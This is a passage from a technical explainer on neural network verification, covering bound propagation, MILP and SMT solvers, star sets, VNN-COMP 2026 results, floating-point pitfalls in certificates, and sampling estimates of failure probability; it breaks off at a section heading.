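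Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten slices makes 100,000 boxes, which is manageable, but cutting each pixel of a 32 by 32 image into just two slices makes about 10^308. PyRAT, a competition program, therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear condition that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. In the example with e = 0.45, the second reading is never below 0.05, so x1 − x2 is never above x1 − 0.05. The latter is also always positive, and therefore

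h2 ≤ x1 − 0.05

Substituting this gives y ≥ x2 + 0.05 ≥ 0.1. The cut proves the requirement without any split because it contains x1 on its own, while the triangle contains only the difference x1 − x2. In larger networks, cuts often link several neurons. α,β-CROWN includes them in its bound propagation, but each cut adds computation, so the program has to find cuts that tighten the bound enough to justify it.

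In 2025 α,β-CROWN gained another step, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the set where a bound has already completed the proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reprints its developers' claim that it more than halved both problem size and running time in one control application. In the example, the linear bound (2·x1 + 16·x2 − 2.8)/9 is negative only in a small triangle at the corner (0.55, 0.05), about 1.6% of the box, so the proof is complete everywhere else. Within the triangle x2 never exceeds 0.107, so the second neuron is always active, y = 2·x2, and the bound is again 0.1.

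### Integer programming and SMT

An alternative is to write the whole network as one exact problem for a general solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds a variable b to each unstable neuron, which must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·b
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

These conditions force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. The solver minimises y. To get bounds, it temporarily lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the conditions to the triangle.

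The tightness of l and u therefore matters here too. Some encodings replace them with one large constant M. With M = 100, the first bound for the example at e = 0.45 is −49.65 instead of −0.1. MILP can use mature commercial solvers, and α,β-CROWN itself passes smaller networks to one, along with tight limits from bound propagation.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. The logical part chooses which neurons are active, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input is consistent with those choices. If none is, the solver looks for a small set of choices that contradict one another. For example, if no input can make neuron 3 active while neuron 7 is inactive, the solver records this conflict and never tries that combination again, whatever the states of the other neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026)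 proposes reusing such conflicts in later queries.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first dedicated solver of this kind by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to neural networks. The solver treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It repairs one inconsistency at a time and splits a neuron only if repairs keep failing. On eight simple properties of a collision avoidance network, Reluplex settled all eight, while the best general SMT solvers settled two and a commercial MILP solver settled three. The MILP solver timed out whenever it had to split but was otherwise fast.

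The collision avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10^90 combinations of states. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits and just under eight hours in total to prove that 42 of these networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead. A later solver, Marabou, adds parallel search. SMT is attractive today mainly because it is flexible with logical conditions such as "if the intruder is close and the last advice was left, then …", but pure bound propagation handles larger networks.

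### Zonotopes and star sets

Set-based methods compute an enclosure of all possible outputs, which is useful when the requirement is not yet final or when another component has to process the result. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of shared error terms. The two readings of the example become

x1 = 1 + e·p and x2 = 0.5 + e·q, with p and q between −1 and 1

The hidden neurons share the same p and q, so the terms in p cancel when the network subtracts h2 from h1. For an unstable neuron, the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new error term for the gap. With e = 0.45, this gives a range for y of −0.1 to 2.01, while the true range is 0.1 to 1.9. The lower end matches that of the linear relaxation, but the upper end is looser than the one obtained with the best slope, because the lower line must be parallel to the upper one. Zonotopes need only simple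 matrix operations, which the programs CORA and PyRAT run on graphics processors.

A star set adds linear conditions on the error terms, so it can take the shape of any bounded region with flat sides. It can therefore represent an unstable neuron exactly by splitting in two. The example's box becomes one star with x1 ≥ x2 and outputs from 0.1 to 1.9, and another with x1 < x2 and outputs from 1.1 to 1.9. If a property fails, the program NNV can use this exact analysis to find every counterexample, which is much more useful to engineers than a single one. However, each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, and finding a star's limits requires solving linear programs. NNV therefore starts with a coarse enclosure and moves to the exact analysis only if the coarse one fails to prove the property.

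### Why exact verification is hard

Nonlinear activation functions make verification hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that questions about the inputs of a linear network are linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. With ReLUs, the problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues argued. As with the exact Lipschitz constant, no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

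The argument shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one has to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU evaluates this clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. An output neuron adds up the results of all n clauses, and the sum reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

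The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the argument must rule these out. The condition that Katz and colleagues print holds for every value in the range and so rules out nothing. This can be repaired with one ReLU, using the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1). It equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only the values 0 and 1.

Verification remains hard under some natural simplifications. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a network's largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard. It also shows that limiting the network to a few inputs does not make the problem easy if the network may be deep. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that the hard cases do not depend on finely tuned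 weights.

### What makes an instance hard in practice

These results concern the worst case, and many real instances are much easier. The difficulty depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons, since the stable ones never need a split. In the example, the second neuron is stable below e = 0.25, and one calculation settles the question.

Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable and enlarge the triangles. A triangle's area is u·|l|/2, which in the example grows from 0.055 at e = 0.3 to 0.28 at e = 0.45. Katz and colleagues measured how larger perturbations affected running time for one collision avoidance network. Each row of the table is one reading.

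| Reading | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 s, proven | 609 s, proven | 24 s, violated | 239 s, violated | 135 s, violated |
| Third | 1 s, proven | 53 s, proven | 99 s, proven | 436 s, proven | 863 s, proven |
| Fifth | 6 s, proven | 221 s, proven | 1,331 s, proven | 4,344 s, proven | 14,560 s, proven |

For the fifth reading, a tenfold increase in disturbance size multiplied the time by more than 2,000. The first reading took longest at 0.025, the largest size that still allowed a proof. This pattern plausibly holds in general, because close to the robustness radius the true minimum is barely above the limit, so even a slightly loose bound fails. Beyond the radius, a counterexample exists and the search may find it quickly. Someone who needs only a usable radius can save a lot of time by stopping well short of the exact value.

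More inputs make input splitting less practical and enlarge the space that must be searched for a counterexample. But the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to difficulty. An image classifier with thousands of inputs can be easy to verify at a tiny perturbation if nearly all its neurons are stable, while Reluplex ran for hours on the collision avoidance networks, which have only five inputs.

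### Reading the result

"Proven" is one of three possible outcomes of a verification run. Programs often report it as "unsat", and it is reliable only if the method is sound. SobolBox, a program in the 2026 competition, searches for the extremes of the output and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

A result of "violated", or "sat", comes with a specific reading, which the analyst should run through the deployed network. In borderline cases, a checker's tolerance can produce a false violation. With e = 0.49999, the lowest output of the example network is 0.00002, so the requirement holds, but a checker that tolerates errors of 0.0001 would accept the reading that produces this output as a violation. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 for this reason, and the input must now satisfy the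 specification exactly. If the output violates the requirement only within the tolerance, the program still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another program's proof.

"Unknown" means that the search found no violation and the bound was too loose to prove the requirement. It is not evidence for or against the network, but the search result and the bound still limit where the true minimum can lie. For the example at e = 0.45 without splitting, the search ends at 0.1 and the linear bound is −0.1, so the true minimum is between them. A program that runs out of time during branch and bound can still report the lowest bound among its open subproblems, which is valid for the whole set. That bound may already prove a slightly weaker requirement.

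Summaries should report separately the inputs proven robust, those misclassified or with a known counterexample, and those left unresolved. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a network with five layers of 100 neurons, Wang and colleagues proved robustness for 16.0% of the images with CROWN alone and for 69.9% with splitting. A gradient-guided attack left 84.2% of the images correctly classified, so 15.8% were misclassified from the start or had a counterexample, and the remaining 14.3% were unresolved. The true robust share could be anywhere from 69.9% to 84.2%, so neither figure should be reported alone as that share.

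## How far proof reaches and how far to trust it

Of the public sources, the annual verification competition (VNN-COMP) shows most clearly what current programs can prove, because the organisers run every program on the same queries. Ladner and colleagues presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Eleven teams entered thirteen programs, and the main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in the 2025 edition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. A benchmark is a set of related queries, such as 200 images to check with one classifier.

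### Rules and results in 2026

Each team chooses one of three rented computers of equal cost, two of which have a graphics processor. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits. The limit was 20 seconds per query for a small sentence classifier and about 20 minutes for a large image classifier. The program with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points, so a perfect total in the main track is 2,400. Without this scaling, the sentence classifier would dominate the ranking, because it accounts for 1,080 of the 3,373 queries.

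| Program | Score | Queries settled | Proven | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, settled 94% of the queries. SuperSimple never splits a problem, so its results show how much the splitting contributes. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

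The verification program Vibecheck came within 3% of the winning score in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, created it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques such as bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming. An engineering team can therefore now build a competitive verification program quickly, but the team will have less experience of where the program's errors are likely to be.

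### What the programs could settle

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks. "Open" means that it reached no verdict in time.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proven | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Camera motion, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
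| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small colour pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first posed the queries about the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

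Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. The networks take 400 to 800 sensor values as input, but the robustness queries vary only 2 to 16 of them, by 5 to 40%. Seven programs settled every query in this benchmark. This is encouraging for anyone using a moderately large neural network that takes sensor data, provided only a few readings are uncertain at once.

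The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, which range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Hu and colleagues certified a classifier with 2 billion parameters, though they had designed it to have a small Lipschitz constant. But no program proved any query about the traffic-sign networks, which use a sign function that jumps from −1 to 1 and so has no useful slope.

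The camera-motion benchmark covers very small movements, typically 0.01 mm along the viewing direction or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. It uses camera images calculated from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room for the positions in that range, and takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel as bounds. The resulting box contains every image from the range, so a proof covers the movement. The box also contains images that no camera position could produce, so the six violations need not correspond to real views. Vibration alone would probably move a robot's camera much further than 0.01 mm, so proofs at this scale would not cover its normal operation.

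None of these shares is a robustness rate. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the proposers removed the queries that simple bound propagation could prove, and for the transformers they also removed those for which an attack had found a counterexample. Teams also supply their own settings for each program, so an ordinary user should expect somewhat weaker results. Ladner and colleagues want to reduce this tuning in future.

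### Networks trained to be provable

Certified training can make proofs easier by including a verification bound in the training objective. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic approaches to robust training. Adversarial training uses PGD to find a harmful perturbation of each training example and trains the network to classify the perturbed example correctly. Interval training passes the whole perturbation set through the layers and penalises the network for the worst output that the interval bounds allow.

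An attack can miss the worst case, while interval bounds usually exaggerate it. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, therefore mixes the two penalties:

loss = (1 − w)·(loss at the attack's input) + w·(loss from the interval bounds)

The designer chooses w between 0 and 1. A larger w makes the network easier to prove, usually at the expense of accuracy.

The example network shows where this loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose training on interval bounds changed its weights so that both hidden neurons computed max(0, x2) and the output added them. Near the nominal reading, the new network would still give y = 2·x2. For sensor errors of up to 0.3, interval propagation would prove the exact minimum of 0.4 instead of a bound of −0.2. Its bounds are easier to prove because it computes a simpler function that ignores x1 everywhere, but ignoring x1 also makes it return 2 instead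 of 1.5 at (0.5, 1).

For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with MTL-IBP. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and disturbance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
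| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Conventionally trained classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training lowers accuracy to about 84% for a disturbance of two brightness levels (2/255) and to 57% for eight levels. An accuracy of 57% is too low for most applications. According to the benchmark's description, these certified results are among the best for this kind of guarantee.

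Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these used about 35 days of computing time. The timeouts also leave it unclear whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but more of its checks timed out. Its true robust accuracy could be between 60.3 and 74.6%, and the standard network's between 66.0 and 72.6%, so the wide network may well be more robust.

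### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention step multiplies weights computed from the input by other values that also depend on the input. A bound that treats the two factors as independent can be very loose. For example, if p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, p·(1 − p) lies between 0.24 and 0.25, but multiplying the intervals for p and 1 − p gives a range from 0.16 to 0.36.

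The transformers in the competition are therefore small, with two or three layers. They classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy and use a simpler normalisation step than usual. The disturbance is one brightness level per pixel.

The competition's proofs about a sentence classifier don't cover the language model that first turns each sentence into a vector. The benchmark represents that vector by 30 numbers, and the program verifies only the small network that classifies them. To build each query, the proposers rewrote a sentence in several ways without changing its meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting vectors. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 662. Each box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not be something a user could type.

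*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the whole of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 50,257 possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It uses the Jacobian to estimate how far a disturbance can move the outputs, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified for 54% of 50 inputs that a disturbance of 0.002 would not change the predicted next token. However, random sampling and gradient attacks refuted some of the certificates issued with that factor. Raising the factor to 2 lowered the certified share to 40%, and the attacks then refuted no certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

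These certificates are not strictly proofs, because nothing guarantees that a factor of 2 is always enough. The disturbance is also tiny, since replacing one word with another would almost certainly change the model's internal vectors by far more than 0.002.

Work on tighter bounds continues in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and in *ZonoGPT* (2026), which is intended for large GPT models. The largest current language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2, and a sound proof about their everyday behaviour still seems far off.

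### When the device rounds differently

Most verification programs prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers, but the device running the network calculates with rounded ones. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference by building networks that detect the precision of the device's arithmetic or the order of its additions. Every verification program they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

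A similar trick works on the example network. Suppose someone adds the constant s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and changes the output to y − 5·(1 − s). In double precision, s is 1 and the output is still y. A program working in double precision therefore still proves the requirement. On a device with single precision, s is 0 and the output is y − 5. Since y never exceeds 4, every reading violates the requirement.

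A verification program that makes no rounding errors can still issue false certificates for a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified program that computes Lipschitz certificates with exact fractions. For each of three image classifiers running in single precision, he found inputs with false certificates, but only at disturbances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the disturbances the classifiers were meant to handle, 0.141 to 0.3, he searched around the certified test images and found no false certificates.

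Murray then altered the handwritten-digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect at the output. In real arithmetic, this hardly changes the network and leaves its Lipschitz constant unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the altered network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced false certificates for 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images.

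The example network shows why this works. Suppose we add 1,000,000 to the bias of both hidden neurons. In real arithmetic, the additions cancel at the output, so y = 2·x2 and the requirement holds for sensor errors of up to 0.48, with a minimum output of 0.04. But near a million, single precision can represent only multiples of 1/16. At the reading (1, 0.02), the hidden values 1,000,001.02 and 1,000,000.98 both round to 1,000,001, so the device returns 0 and violates the requirement.

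If a team trained the network itself, rounding should therefore matter mainly when a proof succeeds only narrowly. It is a more serious concern if the weights come from a supplier the assessor can't fully trust. Unusually large weights or biases are a warning sign that is easy to check for, although their absence proves little.

Murray's remedy keeps the real-number Lipschitz constant and adds an allowance for rounding at every input in the perturbation set. In the altered example network, each hidden value can be off by 1/32, so y can be off by about 1/16. Rounding can affect the output at both the observed reading and the true one, so with reading errors of up to 0.3 and L = 2, the monitor's threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.725.

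This stricter check takes milliseconds per input. On most of Murray's classifiers, it only slightly reduced the number of correct, certified answers. The loss was larger on the CIFAR-10 classifier, but measuring the network's actual rounding in higher precision before deployment recovered most of it. The method applies to fully connected networks with activations such as ReLU that add no rounding of their own, so it excludes the sigmoid. It also assumes the device rounds every operation to the nearest number it can represent. PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but only for runs on ordinary processors.

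Le and Cao cite the 2025 competition's finding that the same verification run can give different results on different hardware because of rounding. They also cite a benchmark of rounding problems on which 3% of the verification programs' verdicts were wrong.

### Wrong answers in the competition

Ladner and colleagues count, for each program, the answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample:

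| Program | Count | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifier (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifier (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifier (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generator (2) |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | hidden counterexamples (1) |

The other five programs, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The count combines invalid counterexamples with false proofs. An analyst can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but that check doesn't expose a false proof. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so the 955 is weak evidence about the reliability of its proofs. For the other programs, the totals do not separate the two kinds of error.

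Each error carries a 150-point penalty, so even a few can lower a score substantially. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in its 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

When two programs disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. Since a 2026 rule change, a counterexample no longer overturns another program's proof if its output violates the requirement only within the tolerance of 0.0001. The organisers check this by running the network on the submitted input with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run also involves rounding, so borderline cases could turn out differently on another system. A project should therefore run each counterexample on its own device.

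This procedure can't expose a false proof if no program finds the counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT claimed to prove all 200 queries, while the next best program proved 123. No program contradicted ACT, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound programs. On CIFAR-100, ACT settled only 49 of 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN settled 160. It would be unwise to rely on ACT's additional transformer proofs until someone has checked them independently.

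Benchmarks with known answers offer a better test. One encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks, much like the argument that shows why verification is hard. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. Even a good program's failure to find a counterexample is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

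Analysts can also test a program on their own network. ACT's developers run the network on sampled inputs and check that every value lies within the calculated bounds. In the example network with errors of up to 0.45, the linear relaxation bounds y between −0.1 and 1.9, so a run in the box that returned 2 would prove that the program had a bug. The test is quick, but passing it does not prove the bounds correct.

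### Proofs that a second program can check

A verification program can also output a proof that a smaller, independent program can check. For the example network with errors of up to 0.45, the proof assumes that y ≤ 0 and then lists the two cases from branch and bound, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2. The lower bounds on y in these cases, 0.1 and 0.6, both contradict the assumption.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is correct. It can do this in exact fractions, without information about how the first program found the split. For larger networks, every subproblem needs its own contradiction, so a proof with 200,000 subproblems is a very long file. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe making them mandatory as a long-term goal.

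Checking a proof by machine removes errors in the reasoning but not errors in its assumptions. The program for which Murray found false certificates had been formally verified, and its proof was correct for real arithmetic. Murray checked his own theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. An assessor should ask which parts of the verification a machine has checked, and whether the file that the program analysed is the one on the device.

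### One certificate, one set of weights

Even a correct proof about one network can't be transferred to another that seems equivalent. Le and Cao's ten networks for classifying digits differed only in their random seed and were almost equally accurate, but the share of images proven robust at a disturbance of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten.

Part of this spread comes from the chosen disturbance size. The average share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008, or by about 30 points for each step of 0.001. If one network withstands disturbances only 0.001 larger than another does, it could therefore score about 30 points higher at 0.007. Comparing robustness radii might have made the ten networks look much more alike. For the networks that detect frost on Mars, the standard deviations ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points.

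Ten networks of one small architecture are too few to give a precise standard deviation, so the figure of 28.9 could easily have been 20. Even so, the result casts doubt on many published comparisons. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 percentage points in certified robustness, and none gave a confidence interval. When a comparison trains only one network per method, a gain of that size could be due to the random seed.

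An operator deploys one particular network, so it is reasonable to train several and keep the one with the most proofs, if the final figure comes from new inputs. Le and Cao object to this practice because it treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. New inputs matter because a network's rank on one half of the Mars images was a poor predictor of its rank on the other half.

A certificate applies only to one set of weights and to the regions around the inputs that the verifier checked. Retraining invalidates it, even if accuracy stays nearly the same. The share of checked inputs that were certified is only an estimate of the share among unchecked inputs, so it needs a confidence bound.

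## Estimating the probability of failure by sampling

Verification programs leave some inputs unresolved and cannot handle the largest networks, but sampling only requires running the network. The analyst draws disturbances from a stated distribution, runs the network on each one and counts the violations to estimate the failure probability. Randomised smoothing and conformal prediction also use samples, but they add a new procedure around the network, while the methods here measure the network as it is.

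### One reading or the whole operating domain

For a single reading x, the failure probability is

p(x) = P(x + error violates the requirement)

Suppose each sensor of the example network has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the nominal reading (1, 0.5), y falls to 0 when the second reading drops by 0.5, which is five standard deviations. The failure probability is therefore about 2.9 × 10^−7, and the first sensor contributes practically nothing to it. If the network takes ten readings a second, each with a new error, it violates the requirement about once every four days.

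Worst-case analysis is not useful here. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so any perturbation set that covers all of them also contains violations. But if the errors cannot exceed 0.3, the earlier proofs show that the failure probability is exactly zero.

The failure probability for a whole operating domain is the average of p(x) over the readings the system encounters. If every true value in the example's domain is equally likely, the average is about 2%, roughly 70,000 times the value at (1, 0.5). Nearly all of this average comes from true values close to x2 = 0, where a tiny error is enough to cause a failure. A failure probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also states which readings it covers.

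In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed this probability as a measure of robustness. They argue that a network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, and that the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. They make an exception for deliberate attacks, where the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

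### Plain Monte Carlo and the zero-failure rule

In plain Monte Carlo, the analyst draws n independent disturbances, counts k violations and estimates the failure probability p as k/n. The relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(n·p)), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100/p samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule as 10^(r+2) samples for a probability of 10^−r. The example needs about 350 million samples.

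A safety claim usually needs an upper limit more than an estimate. Adding a multiple of the standard error to k/n does not work for rare failures, because with no violations both the estimate and its calculated error are zero. The exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, avoids this problem. It is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur in only 5% of experiments:

Σ C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

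If n samples contain no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure probability satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million samples with no violations. It takes about 4.7 million samples if there is one violation and 6.3 million if there are two.

The analyst has to choose n in advance, because repeating a test until a run contains no violations invalidates the guarantee. A test of the minimum size also rejects many networks that meet the claim. In the example, the true probability of a violation is less than a third of one in a million, but 3 million samples have only a 42% chance of containing no violations. With 10 million samples, the test allows up to four violations, and the chance of passing rises to 84%.

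A claim that the failure probability is at most some threshold should be checked against the upper confidence limit. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, consider two violations in 30 samples and ask whether the failure probability is at most 1%. The exact test gives no support for this, since a network with a failure probability of 1% would produce two or fewer violations 99.67% of the time. They then compute an approximate lower limit of 1.5% and treat it as evidence for the claim, but a lower limit above 1% is evidence against it. The upper limit is 19.5% with the exact method and 19.0% with their approximation, both well above 1%.

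### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution q, under which violations are common, and corrects for the change by giving each sample x the weight p(x)/q(x). Here p(x) is the density of x under the real distribution, and q(x) is its density under q. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the violating samples divided by the total number of samples.

For the example, the analyst can centre the second reading on 0 instead of 0.5 and keep the standard deviation of 0.1. About half the samples then violate the requirement. The weight of a sample is

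w = exp(50·x2 − 12.5)

A reading with x2 = 0 gets a weight of 3.7 × 10^−6, and readings further below 0, which are less likely in reality, get smaller weights. About 570 samples are enough for a relative error of 10%.

A q that produces a larger share of violations can give a less accurate estimate for the same number of samples. With q centred on −0.3, almost every sample is a violation, but few samples fall just below 0, where the most likely real violations lie. The same accuracy now takes about 46,000 samples, and an estimate from 570 samples will usually be too low.

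Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. Each weight is a product of factors from all the inputs, so small mismatches accumulate. Making q 10% too wide in every input causes a negligible loss of information when there are two inputs, but with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the weights vary so much that 160,000 samples give about as much information as one.

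Shifting the centre of the sampling distribution without changing its width can still work with many inputs. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies this to the stability of soil slopes with 200 random inputs. With 300 shifted samples, the estimated failure probability was 9.1 × 10^−4, with an interval from 6.5 to 12.0 × 10^−4. A standard curve fitted to unshifted samples, few of which were failures, gave an estimate 2.7 times as high. Such a curve could as easily underestimate the probability, so an analyst should not read a small failure probability off its tail.

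### Multilevel splitting

Splitting does not require the analyst to know where the failures are. It needs only a score that shows how close each sample is to failing, which for the example network is y itself. The version that Webb and colleagues adapted works as follows:

1. Draw N disturbed readings from the real distribution and compute y for each.
2. Set a level so that one tenth of the readings have a y at or below it, and discard the rest.
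3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N readings again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps that never take y above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2. Once a level would fall to 0 or below, count the share of readings that violate the requirement and stop.

The estimate is the product of the shares. For the example, the levels are:

| Level | y at or below | Probability so far |
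|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.256 | 10^−4 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 10^−5 |
| 6 | 0.049 | 10^−6 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.9 × 10^−7 |

Seven levels suffice, and no step has to estimate a share smaller than one tenth.

The random steps in the fourth stage must reproduce the real distribution below the level. The usual method, Metropolis–Hastings, proposes a nearby reading and compares its density with the current reading's. Suppose the level is 0.744 and the second reading is 0.35. Moving it to 0.30 would reduce the density to 42% of its current value, so the method accepts the move with a probability of 42%. Moving it to 0.40 would give y = 0.8, which is above the level, so the method rejects the move and the reading stays at 0.35.

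If no violation is possible, the levels never reach 0 and the procedure runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. The true failure probability may still be above that minimum, and the exact binomial bound does not apply because the samples are no longer independent draws from the real distribution.

If the samples at each level were independent, the example would need about 40,000 of them for a 10% error:

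| Method | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 350 million |
| Splitting, independent samples | 40,000 |
| Importance sampling, centred on x2 = 0 | 570 |

The random steps add considerably to the number of network runs that splitting needs. With the settings from the first experiment by Webb and colleagues, 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per sample at every level, the example would take about 60 million runs for an error of about 7.5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 620 million for the same error, only about ten times as many. The advantage of splitting grows quickly as failures become rarer. At a failure probability of 10^−12, splitting would need about 3.5 times as many runs as in the example for the same accuracy, while plain Monte Carlo would need almost 300,000 times as many.

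### Correlated chains and missed regions

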